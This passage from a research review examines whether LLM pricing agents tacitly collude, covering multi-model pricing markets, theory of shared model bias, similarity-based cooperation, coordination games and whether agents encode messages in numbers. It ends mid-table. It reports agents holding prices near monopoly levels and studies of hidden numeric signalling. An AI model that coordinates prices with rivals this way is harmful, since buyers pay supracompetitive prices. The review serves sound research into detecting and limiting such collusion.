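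The questions the models lost show what their defaults are. Choosing among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people settled on Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. Choosing among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. When the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, people trying to coordinate chose money and scored 4.33. The models scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when not asked to coordinate.

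These habits don't fit well with human ones. In Nottingham, a pool that mixed people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model scored 0.87 lower than people alone when the task was to coordinate. Telling a model that it and its partner came from Nottingham helped a good deal. On a question about times of the week, this prompt made the models choose Saturday night almost every time, as people do.

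The researchers ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes made results worse. At the high setting, the larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first item on the list, which does not help when the partner's list is in a different order. It also chose answers for obscure reasons. With the Nottingham prompt, it often chose 1978 because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league that year. Longer reasoning turns up more candidates, and the partner may not settle on the same one.

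Arbitrary rules like these may work very well in a market, though. The researchers shuffled the options, but sellers running the same model with the same prompt see nearly identical text, so even a rule like "take the first" would give them the same answer every time.

The models also did well in one game where the players' interests conflict. In the Bargaining Table, two players sit on a 9×9 board with several discs, and each chooses who should get each disc. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20 percent of that value. The researchers matched the larger GPT-oss model with recorded choices from 93 students. The model behaved much like a rule that gives each disc to the nearer player, and it and the student together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 when both players were students. Distance gives the players an obvious way to divide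 the discs, even though each would rather have all of them.

### Four small models in eleven markets

Lee ran the most informative pricing experiment for this question on September 16 and 17, 2026, using the four-seller market from the first section. Each seller was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee tested 11 combinations of sellers. Four used one model for all four sellers, six used two models with two sellers each, and one used all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, which took 176,000 model calls in total.

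The prompt was shortened from one used by Fish and colleagues. It gave each agent the goal of maximizing cumulative profit over the long run, the number of sellers, the unit cost of 1 and the permitted price range of 0 to 5. It did not mention rivals' strategies, undercutting or coordination. Every round, each agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and two notes of up to 40 words each that it had written the round before.

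Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05. DeepSeek's opening prices averaged 2.74 and GPT's 1.87, and both varied a good deal. Claude's price is halfway between the lowest and highest permitted prices, which could be another case of a model choosing the middle, but this is only a guess because Lee did not vary the limits. Neither Gemini nor Claude used the ceiling of 5 as a focal point.

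Prices then fell for a while and stopped falling. In the table, a rival undercuts a seller when it moves its price from at or above the seller's to at least a cent below it. The seller answers if it cuts its own price in the next round.

| Model | Rounds with a price change, 2–30 | Rounds with a price change, 31–200 | Undercuts answered, 2–30 | Undercuts answered, 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50% | 8% | 51% | 22% |
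| Claude | 27% | 3% | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 77% | 27% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 40% | 23% | 23% | 30% |

After round 30, a third of the Gemini sellers and two-fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price again. When a rival undercut a Gemini or Claude seller in this period, the seller did not retaliate in the next round about four times in five. If fear of retaliation was keeping prices high, it had little basis. But many of these undercuts were probably only a cent or two, which weakens the evidence. Claude sellers cut their own price after only 18 percent of the undercuts, yet they ended up within two cents of the rival after 59 percent. A seller that ignores a one-cent undercut might still respond to a cut of 50 cents, and Lee did not force any large cuts.

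The opening prices also help explain how some of these agents kept prices above the competitive level without talking, which groups of four people could not do. In Lee's markets with four Claude sellers, prices settled between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 rounds, and 17 of the 20 runs ended close to the monopoly profit. These agents started above the monopoly price and came down, so no seller had to lead the others up at a loss, and they only had to stop cutting before they reached the competitive price.

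### Sellers stuck at 3.00

In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00. Each seller earned about 0.034 per round, less than half the Nash profit of 0.082. By the market's formula, a seller that dropped to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54, sixteen times as much. The agents nonetheless described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

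A reward and punishment strategy makes no sense at this price, because the usual threat, a permanent return to the Nash price, would have more than doubled everyone's profit. A shared default explains these runs better, though not completely. Lee's figures imply that nearly every Gemini seller changed its price at least once in rounds 2 to 30, so the sellers in the frozen runs must have left 3.00 and come back. They seem to have returned because it was the opening price.

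The other single-model markets behaved differently. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled between 1.60 and 2.20. The GPT markets never settled. Fourteen of their 20 runs drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, and two fell below cost. The GPT agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers and adjust when the gap became too large. Each seller followed whoever had changed price last, and prices kept drifting.

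### Who gained when models met

If high prices came from models sharing a default, mixing models should lower them. The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the models in it. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of its last 50 rounds.

| Market | Collusion index | Average of its single-model markets | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
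|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| Claude | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Mixing made no significant difference overall. The average was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than its parts, and half of its runs ended near the Nash profit. In two-model markets, the result depended on which models were paired. Lee attributes the pattern to where each model starts and when it stops adjusting. A market with Gemini starts higher, so it tends to end higher. Claude starts lower and follows DeepSeek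 down before it stops. The individual effects are uncertain because none of the seven remains significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

Sellers that settled on slightly lower prices earned more. In markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, and Claude more than Gemini. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini's prices averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79. That six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller an advantage worth 28 percent of the gap between monopoly and Nash profits. GPT earned less than every model it was paired with, even those with similar average prices, because it tended to price above them just after they had cut their prices and below them just after they had raised them. With all four models in the market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and GPT still earned the least.

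Lee's results fit a loose version of the default explanation, in which it is enough for several models to start with high prices and stop cutting them. They are hard to reconcile with the simplest version, in which agents need the same model to arrive at the same high price. The results all come from one prompt and from cheap models that did almost no reasoning, which are probably the agents most likely to rely on defaults.

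### How a common bias could sustain itself

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how a shared bias affects sellers who never react to each other. Two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its advice. In one version of the market, each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the low-price seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller therefore earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

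The language model has a hidden leaning, which favors high prices with probability θ and low prices otherwise. Each seller receives advice that agrees with the leaning with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. Sellers raise ρ when they set the model to give consistent answers instead of varied ones. Both sellers charge the high price with probability

$$P(\text{both high}) = \theta\rho^2 + (1-\theta)(1-\rho)^2$$

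Suppose θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9. A seller advised "high" faces a rival with the same advice 82 percent of the time, so it earns 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5, or 2.73 on average. A seller advised "low" faces a high-price rival only 18 percent of the time and earns 2.27 on average. High prices therefore look more profitable in the data, although each seller advised "high" would have earned more by charging a low price. If the model's developer later retrains it on these results, θ goes up, and the next round of advice favors high prices more strongly.

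With noisier advice, the effect reverses. At a ρ of 0.7, sellers with "high" advice earn 2.37 and those with "low" advice earn 2.63, so retraining moves the model toward low prices. If $r$ is half the profit that each seller earns when both charge the high price (1.5 here), the turning point is

$$\rho_c = \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

which is about 0.79 in this market. Above it, the starting point matters. With ρ at 0.9, a model that begins with θ above 0.08 ends up at 0.92, and one that begins below 0.08 ends up recommending low prices. A slight initial bias toward high prices is therefore enough, as long as the advice is consistent. Cao and Hu also find that less frequent retraining on larger batches of data makes the high-price outcome more likely for a model that starts above the threshold, because chance results are less able to push it back down.

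The argument is weakest on retraining. Cao and Hu note that AI companies collect user conversations by default and that many prices are public. But a company would also need some indication of each seller's profits, and Cao and Hu don't show that any company updates a model this way. Nobody retrained Lee's models between rounds, so the feedback loop can't explain those results. The first half of the argument needs no retraining, since two sellers with the same biased adviser will both tend to charge high prices from the first day.

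The June 2026 revision of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026) adds that anything that loosens the link between the model's leaning and the sellers' prices, including a greater variety of AI providers, favors competition. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses a different theoretical model and also finds that consumers do worse as firms' algorithms become more correlated.

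Buying models from different companies may not make their behavior much less alike, though. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes research by Jiang and colleagues in which models from different companies gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, with an 82 percent overlap between one DeepSeek and one Qwen model. The causes are unclear, but Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data, training on other models' output and similar safety training, and Cao and Hu suggest much the same causes. Lee's most collusive market combined models from Google and Anthropic, both of which happened to start high.

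### When a model knows that its rival is similar

A shared default works even if neither agent knows about it. An agent that does know could also reason that a rival who thinks exactly as it does will probably make the same choice, so it should choose the action that is best when both choose it. Evidential decision theorists accept this argument because the agent's choice is good evidence of what its rival will do, while causal decision theorists reject it because the agent's choice doesn't cause its rival's.

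Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where both players would do better if both cooperated. They gave each model a score from 0 to 100 percent for its similarity to the other player and ran ten trials at each level. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0 percent and switched to always cooperating, completing the change somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and not at all at 100 percent.

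In their written reasoning, several models treated the score as the probability that the other player would do the same as they did. Kundu and colleagues formalized this as a rule in which a player considering a change of action assumes that the other will make the same change with probability $b$. In Cao and Hu's market with the profits above, a seller considering a move from the high price to the low one would expect to earn $2b + 3.5(1 - b)$, compared with 3 for staying, so it stays if $b$ is greater than one-third. This reasoning involves no threat or signal, and it applies even if the two sellers never meet again.

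Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose, even when Kundu and colleagues told the models it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified such a score as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent.

This kind of reasoning probably plays little part in the pricing experiments so far, because the prompts don't tell agents that they are facing a similar model. Telling them might make little difference in some games. When Ballestero and colleagues told their models that the other player was an identical copy, the average agreement rate changed by about two percentage points at most, which could be chance. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, agents told that they are similar can cooperate without first building trust through prices. A firm that told its pricing agent which model its rival used might get higher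 prices without either agent making an offer.

### What defaults leave unexplained

The strongest evidence that defaults alone don't explain the results comes from Lee's own data. When two Gemini sellers met two Claude sellers, their opening prices were 50 cents apart, yet in 14 of the 20 runs the two models ended up with practically the same profit, which implies practically the same price. Fixed defaults would have kept the prices apart, so at least one side must have changed its price in response to the other's.

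In the early rounds, the sellers responded to each other's prices. Between rounds 2 and 30, a Gemini seller priced 10 cents above its cheapest rival tended to lower its price in the next round by about 4 cents more than one that was level with its rival. DeepSeek sellers responded almost as strongly. After round 30, Gemini's response fell to half a cent. The important adjustments had already happened by then, so someone who looked only at the later rounds would wrongly conclude that the agents ignored each other.

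Mixed markets also settled about as reliably as uniform ones when GPT was absent, in 50 of 60 runs compared with 52 of 60. Keppo and colleagues report experiments with larger and smaller versions of a model that suggest how different sellers can manage this. In one, the larger agent planned to stay just below its rival's lower price of $1.80, which would win customers without setting off a price war. That plan takes into account what the rival charges and how it might respond, which a seller with a fixed price in mind would not need to consider.

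But nearly all the early price changes in Lee's markets were cuts, from prices so high that a seller would have profited from a cut even if no rival had changed its price. Ordinary competition would also have brought prices down, but it would have kept lowering them to 1.33. The signalling view has to explain why the agents stopped so far above that. They may have taken their rivals' steady prices as a sign that everyone was willing to hold, or they may have had no further reason to change their own. The GPT sellers kept adjusting to their rivals for all 200 rounds, and their markets were the least coordinated.

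## The case that agents read moves poorly

The sceptical view of signalling rests mostly on games in which language model agents have often done badly. In these games, the players need a pattern that runs over several rounds, and each can learn it only from what the other does. Identical sellers can coordinate by copying each other's prices, but copying isn't enough in these games.

### A game that rewards taking turns

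The best-known example is a game called Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used the payoffs below, with the football fan's points listed first.

| | Ballet fan goes to football | Ballet fan goes to ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football fan goes to football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
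| **Football fan goes to ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

A shared default can make coordination harder. If two copies of a model have different favorite places and each always chooses its own, they go to different places every night and earn nothing.

Suppose the pair plays ten rounds. If they always go to football, the football fan earns 100 points and the ballet fan 70. If they take turns, each earns 85. Both patterns give the pair 170 points in total, the most it can earn, so taking turns splits the points equally without lowering the total. The players do much worse in the random equilibrium, where each picks their own favorite with probability 10/17, which makes the other indifferent between the two options. On average, they then meet in only 48 percent of rounds and earn about 41 points each.

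Players who can't talk can propose taking turns only through their moves, and the first such move is ambiguous. A football fan who expects the partner to insist on ballet earns 7 by going along and nothing by refusing, so giving way once could be an offer to take turns or simply a concession. Switching back to football in the next round makes the offer clearer, but the player risks earning nothing if the partner chooses ballet again. A player who takes that risk to establish a pattern is signaling through action, and the partner has to recognize the signal.

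### GPT-4 predicted the pattern and ignored it

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. The program stood in for human players, who often end up taking turns in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favorite in every round, so it matched its partner only half the time and earned 50 points. Following the pattern would have earned it 85.

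The result didn't depend on the details of the prompt. The researchers changed the order and names of the options, described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, and presented the game as a cooking competition or a joint project. They also gradually shifted the payoffs until GPT-4's preferred option changed, and GPT-4 then switched to the new one and stuck to it.

Stubbornness can be a reasonable bargaining strategy. If the partner gives in, GPT-4 earns 10 in every round instead of an average of 8.5. But bargaining can't explain why GPT-4 still insisted on its favorite in round 10. GPT-4 knew that the game had ten rounds, and the program chose GPT-4's less preferred option in every even-numbered round. Insisting in round 10 earned nothing, and there were no later rounds in which the partner could give in.

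To test whether GPT-4 had failed to detect the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 on, or from round 3 when it observed the game without playing. GPT-4 could therefore detect the pattern but didn't use it when choosing its own move.

GPT-4 did much better when Akata and colleagues prompted it to predict the other player's move and think through the outcomes before choosing. With this prompt, it took turns from round 5. They also tested the prompt in games between GPT-4 and 195 people. In Battle of the Sexes, people who played the version that predicted first coordinated with it more often and scored higher than people who played the ordinary version. They were also more likely to think they were playing another person.

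The experiment is old by the standards of the field. The 2023 preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, already reported that GPT-4 failed to alternate. GPT-4 also had to answer with a single token, in effect one letter, so it could not reason in writing in the ordinary version. The improvement from predicting first suggests that this restriction mattered.

### What newer models do

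Later models vary widely in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated game and GPT-4o coordinated moderately, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Claude's agents were already better coordinated in the first round, before there were any moves to read, so their success may not be evidence that they read each other's moves well. The measure also counts any matching choice, so a pair that always does what one player prefers scores as well as a pair that takes turns.

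The broadest test of 2026 models is Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including Battle of the Sexes with the payoffs Akata and colleagues used. The models' coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso concludes that models from different developers have converged on similar coordination behavior, though their willingness to cooperate in other games differs enormously.

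These rates average over six games, so they can't show whether the newer models take turns. One of the games is matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so good players match only half the time. Two others are versions of the stag hunt, in which both players do best by making the same choice every round.

The experiment included the right test, in which models played Battle of the Sexes against programs that always chose the model's favorite option, always chose the other, or alternated. A model that stubbornly chose its favorite would match the first program in every round, the second in none and the third in half, averaging 50 percent. One that quickly learned to follow its partner would match all three close to 100 percent of the time. However, Affonso reports only the pooled coordination rate, and the nine frontier models, including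 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each program only once. These models also never played each other, so the data can't show whether two of them would start taking turns by themselves.

### People need time as well

Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) provide a human comparison in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*. They paired up 568 people online to play a game called Battle of the Exes, in which two former partners each want to visit one of two coffee shops. One shop is better, but neither person enjoys the visit if they run into each other. In each round, the players each went to one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent and the other paid 2 or 4 cents, depending on the group, but neither player earned anything if both went to the same one.

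Pairs could share the better target fairly by taking turns. Each player could also keep to one location, which was fair because the better target appeared at the top or bottom of the screen at random.

Some pairs chose simultaneously, as language model agents usually do. Over 50 or 60 rounds, they earned about 70 percent of the available money, compared with 50 percent for random choices. They often split it unevenly. Hawkins and Goldstone measured fairness as the number of times the less successful player got the better target, divided by the same count for the other player. This ratio averaged 0.62 when the better target paid 2 cents and 0.51 when it paid 4 cents, so in the 4-cent group one player typically got it about twice as often as the other.

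Other pairs steered their markers across the screen in real time and could change direction when they saw where their partner was heading. They earned 84 percent of the available money, with a fairness of 0.69. They could negotiate through movement in each round, because both could head for the better target until one gave way. When the better target paid 4 cents, these contests lasted longer at first, but the pairs later settled into more stable patterns. Responding within a round clearly helped, and agents that submit one choice per round can't do this.

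People often fail at this too. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, about half of the pairs developed a convention in their first session (10 of 20 in one condition and 9 of 20 in the other), so it would be unfair to expect two language model agents to take turns in every ten-round game. GPT-4's failure is more serious because its partner was already alternating and GPT-4 only had to follow.

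Tabular learners do very badly at taking turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had two to ten Q-learners compete for a prize that only one could win in full each round. The learners often divided their total winnings quite evenly, with fairness scores above 0.9. But players can reach equal totals without taking turns, since one could win the first fifty rounds and another the next fifty. On measures that account for the order of wins, the learners did worse than agents moving at random, by 34 to 74 percent on one measure.

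### Reading a hint in Hanabi

In Battle of the Sexes, a player may understand an offer and still refuse it. Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, avoids this problem because everyone shares the same score. Players build five stacks, one per color, each in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain color or number. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrong play, and a perfect game scores 25.

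A hint often implies more than its literal meaning. Suppose the red 1 is on the table and no other stack has been started. Your teammate spends a token to tell you that your second card is red. Taken literally, the hint means only that this card is red and your others are not. Each color has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5, so nine red cards are unaccounted for, ignoring any you can see in other hands. Two of those nine are 2s, so on the literal reading the chance that you can safely play your card is 2/9, or 22 percent.

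But your teammate can see the card and chose to spend a scarce token on it now. Suppose they would give this hint 75 percent of the time if the card were a 2, and 10 percent of the time if it were any other red card. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{red 2} \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{\frac{2}{9}\times 0.75}{\frac{2}{9}\times 0.75 + \frac{7}{9}\times 0.10} \approx 0.68$$

The extra information comes entirely from asking why your teammate would act this way. A seller must reason in much the same way to understand why a rival would raise its price and lose customers.

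In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reasoning in five-player games. An agent giving a hint wrote down its reason and how it expected the teammate to interpret the hint. The teammate wrote down its actual interpretation, and another language model scored how well the statements agreed. DeepSeek-R1, the best player among the 14 models, scored 87 out of 100 for interpreting hints but only 68 for predicting how others would interpret its own. Every other model also scored lower for prediction than for interpretation. A similar weakness could cause trouble in a market, where a seller deciding whether to risk a price rise has to guess how its rivals will interpret it.

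Models that interpreted hints better also scored higher in the game (a correlation of 0.76), although more capable models might simply be better at both. Game scores were low, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging 30 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 averaging 28.6.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found better play under different conditions. It tested 17 models from 2025 and earlier in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The table compares their scores with those of people and specialized programs.

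| Player | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Models that don't reason at length before answering | Below 10 |
| Best reasoning models, such as o3 and Grok-3-mini | About 15–18 |
| Experienced human players | About 18–23 |
| R3D2, an agent trained to play Hanabi with different team sizes | At least 20 with two to four players, about 18 with five |
| Programs that search through possible moves | Above 23 |

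The best language models achieved their scores with software that listed which cards each player could still be holding, given the hints so far, and a prompt that included strategy advice. When the models had to work out the possibilities and track them in their own notes, as pricing agents do with their rivals' behavior, scores fell by 1.2 points for o3 and by about 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the poor play therefore comes from losing track of the game rather than misunderstanding a teammate.

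Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Ramesh and colleagues measured a two-player score of 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1 with a simple prompt, whereas its score in an earlier benchmark was 6.

The specialized programs coordinate much better than the language models, but many of them depend on private conventions. Early agents trained through self-play scored around 24 with copies of themselves and much less with unfamiliar partners. The language models were more flexible. When Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent on a team of o4-mini agents, the team's score fell between the scores each model got with copies of itself. If each model had been using a private code, the mixed team should have scored lower than both. This supports the idea that agents from different companies can interpret each other's moves to some degree, even if none of them is an expert.

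Training can also improve this ability quickly. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on Hanabi moves that another language model had rated, and its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, to about 12. The trained model also did better at a different game of tacit coordination, in which ten agents each name a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's numbers and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The share of games won rose from 61 to 73 percent in one set of 200 games and from 60.5 to 71.5 percent in another.

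### From observation to belief to action

GPT-4's failure to act on its own predictions may not be a quirk of one early model. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found similar problems inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions, A and B, against an opponent that chose A with a fixed probability. The model could see the payoffs and all past moves but had to estimate that probability.

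To measure what the models had learned, Sobotka and colleagues asked each one to estimate its opponent's behavior. They also used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts that behavior from the numbers inside the model just before it chooses. They call the probe's result an internal belief, meaning only that the information is present in an easily readable form. In four of the five things they tested across three kinds of games, the internal beliefs were more accurate than the models' stated ones.

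But even the internal beliefs became unreliable when the task needed several steps of reasoning. With one step, the larger models' internal beliefs were right about which of two types of opponent they faced more than 75 percent of the time. With two steps, accuracy fell below 65 percent. The models also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. By round 10, their internal updates matched correct Bayesian updates less than half as well as they had at the start. In Llama, the opponent's middle moves were harder to recover than its first and latest ones. An agent with these weaknesses might notice a rival's latest price rise but fail to connect it with a similar rise eight rounds earlier.

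The second problem was turning beliefs into actions. In the Battle of the Sexes table above, a football fan who believes that the partner will choose ballet with 90 percent probability expects to earn 1.0 from football and 6.3 from ballet. Finding the best choice takes only simple arithmetic, but the open models often got such choices wrong. In about 95 percent of games, the model would have earned more by choosing the best action given its own internal belief. Llama got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play. Its internal beliefs were accurate enough that acting on them optimally would have closed 96 percent of the remaining gap.

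Part of the reason was that the models preferred the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90 percent when it was the right answer, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was right. Such a preference is another possible source of shared defaults.

Putting the internal belief into the prompt strongly affected the models' choices but didn't consistently raise their payoffs, whereas GPT-4 had improved when asked to predict first. The methods differ slightly, since Akata and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to think through the outcomes, while Sobotka and colleagues supplied an estimate and asked for a choice.

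These tests are better evidence about the skills signalling requires than about signalling itself. The opponent in the two-action games followed a fixed probability, so its moves contained no messages, and the models had to answer with a single letter. In a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. Pricing agents choose among far more options, but nearby prices usually earn similar profits, so a small mistake costs them less.

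### Messages that agents don't think to send

An agent also has to think of sending a message. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Numbers Start Talking*, using pairs of agents running the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In each round, the agents wrote ten numbers before playing a simple game. Some were told to use the numbers to communicate but were not given a code, while others were only asked to write numbers.

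The researchers measured how predictable the numbers were using normalized entropy,

$$\frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log m}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the output made up by number $i$, and $m$ is how many different numbers there are. The score is 1 if every number is equally common and 0 if the agents always write the same one. Agents that weren't asked to communicate scored about 0.95 with decimal numbers, close to the 0.98 or 0.99 of a random number generator. Agents told to communicate scored between 0.21 and 0.62. With hexadecimal numbers, the difference was smaller.

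GPT-4o therefore didn't start using a free channel as a code without being told to. Bidders in the American spectrum auctions hid messages in the last digits of their bids without any such instruction, but they had millions of dollars at stake.

Even the structured numbers may not have meant much. If one of ten possible numbers makes up 90 percent of the output and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.24, so a low score could come from agents repeating themselves. And as Lowe and colleagues warned, a pattern in the messages doesn't show that other agents respond to them. In single-round games, the numbers usually made little difference to cooperation, and in Snowdrift they had no visible effect. In the stag hunt, cooperation between an agent with a cooperative personality and one with a selfish personality fell when they communicated in decimal numbers. It also fell when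 they could talk in plain English, so the number code can't be the only reason.

### How far these failures carry over to pricing

Pricing experiments provide a little evidence for the sceptical view. In a small test by the consultancy Keystone, sellers running GPT-4o and o3-mini ended at competitive prices. This is a counterexample to the idea that language model agents always keep prices high, but it doesn't show that these models are unable to coordinate, especially since Fish and colleagues found that changing a couple of sentences in the prompt could change prices substantially.

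The results from other games have two main weaknesses as evidence about today's pricing agents. First, many of the models were old or small, and several had to answer without reasoning, which is where the failures were worst. Second, the games differ from pricing, where sellers with equal costs don't need to take turns because they can charge the same high price. Some newer models also respond strongly to what their partners do. In Affonso's cooperation games, the frontier Claude models cooperated about nine times in ten after their partner had cooperated and less than one time in ten after it had not.

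Some markets do resemble the harder games. Sellers with different costs may need to agree on unequal shares, like the unequal pairs at Chapman. Two firms dividing equally profitable products face a version of the coffee shop problem. Poor results in Battle of the Sexes are a better guide to these markets than to one with identical sellers.

GPT-4 couldn't follow an alternating partner in 2023, but it kept prices well above the competitive level in Fish and colleagues' experiments the following winter. Failure at one game therefore doesn't rule out high prices in another. Still, if GPT-4 could ignore such a simple pattern even after learning to predict it, its high prices are weaker evidence that it understood what its rival was doing. The pricing agents did have written notes and space to reason, which may have partly made up for this weakness.

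## Tests that change what the agent sees and whom it faces

If agents keep prices high by reading each other's moves, prices should fall when an experimenter hides those moves and should vary with the opponent's behavior. If prices are high mostly because the agents share a default, neither hiding moves nor changing the opponent should matter much. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 made these changes, and some made them one at a time.

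### Hiding the rival's price and summarizing the past

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two markets. The first is the two-seller market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment. In the second, which is harsher, two sellers offer an identical product that costs 0.10 to make. The seller with the lower price serves all 1,000 buyers, who will pay up to 0.36, and sellers that tie split the buyers. If both charge 0.36, each earns 130, but a seller that undercuts slightly earns almost 260, so competition should push the price down nearly to cost.

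When the agents worked much like those of Fish and colleagues, the market price ended on average 85 percent of the way from cost to the ceiling in five runs of 300 rounds. These agents had the profit prompt, set a price every round, and saw the last 100 rounds listed one by one, including the rival's prices. When the agents instead saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, the price ended at about 0.113.

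The prompt stated the price above which nobody would buy. This ceiling gave both agents an obvious focal point, which may have helped the first group.

The two set-ups differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately in the other market. The index in the table is based on prices, with 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, and each row averages five runs.

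| Change from the first set-up | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Choose from 21 listed prices | 1.09 |
| Give a probability for each listed price | 1.07 |
| Listed prices, and only the last 5 rounds shown | 1.13 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| History summarized | 0.53 |
| Summarized and hidden | 0.31 |
| Summarized, hidden, and probabilities | 0.24 |
| The same, revised every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

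Prices depended heavily on the information the agents saw and little on the form of their answers. Summarizing the history lowered prices in all five runs. Hiding the rival's price had a similar effect on average, but the runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, and the highest matched some runs with nothing hidden. One reason may be that a seller can infer a good deal about its rival's price from its own sales. Under the market's formula, a seller charging 1.90 sells about 37 units if its rival also charges 1.90, but only 14 if the rival charges 1.47.

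The effect of the summary is more surprising, because the summary still included the rival's average price. It had one row for each price the agent had charged, with average sales and profits, so the agent could no longer see the order of events. The agent might learn that its rival charged 1.75 on average in the rounds when the agent charged 1.90, but not whether the rival was following its price up or undercutting it. The signalling view predicts this result, because an agent has to see the order of prices to recognise a signal and its answer. Showing the agent five rounds in order was enough to keep prices high, which also fits that view.

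However, the summary also makes it easier to find the most profitable price without thinking about the rival. A raw list that ends in many identical prices may encourage an agent to repeat the last one. Agents in the first set-up repeated their price in 92 percent of their last 50 decisions, compared with 55 percent when the history was summarized and the rival hidden. Each agent in the first set-up could also have earned roughly a fifth to a quarter more for one round by undercutting its rival. Either they expected undercutting to backfire or they had stopped looking for a better price. Showing the agents a raw list with the rival's prices in scrambled order would help separate these explanations, but Bichler and colleagues did not try it.

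### The same agent against different opponents

The next table comes from the same two-seller market. The agent always sees the full record, and only its opponent changes. Each row covers two to five runs, so small differences mean little.

| Opponent | Runs | Agent's price index | Opponent's price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another such agent | 3 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
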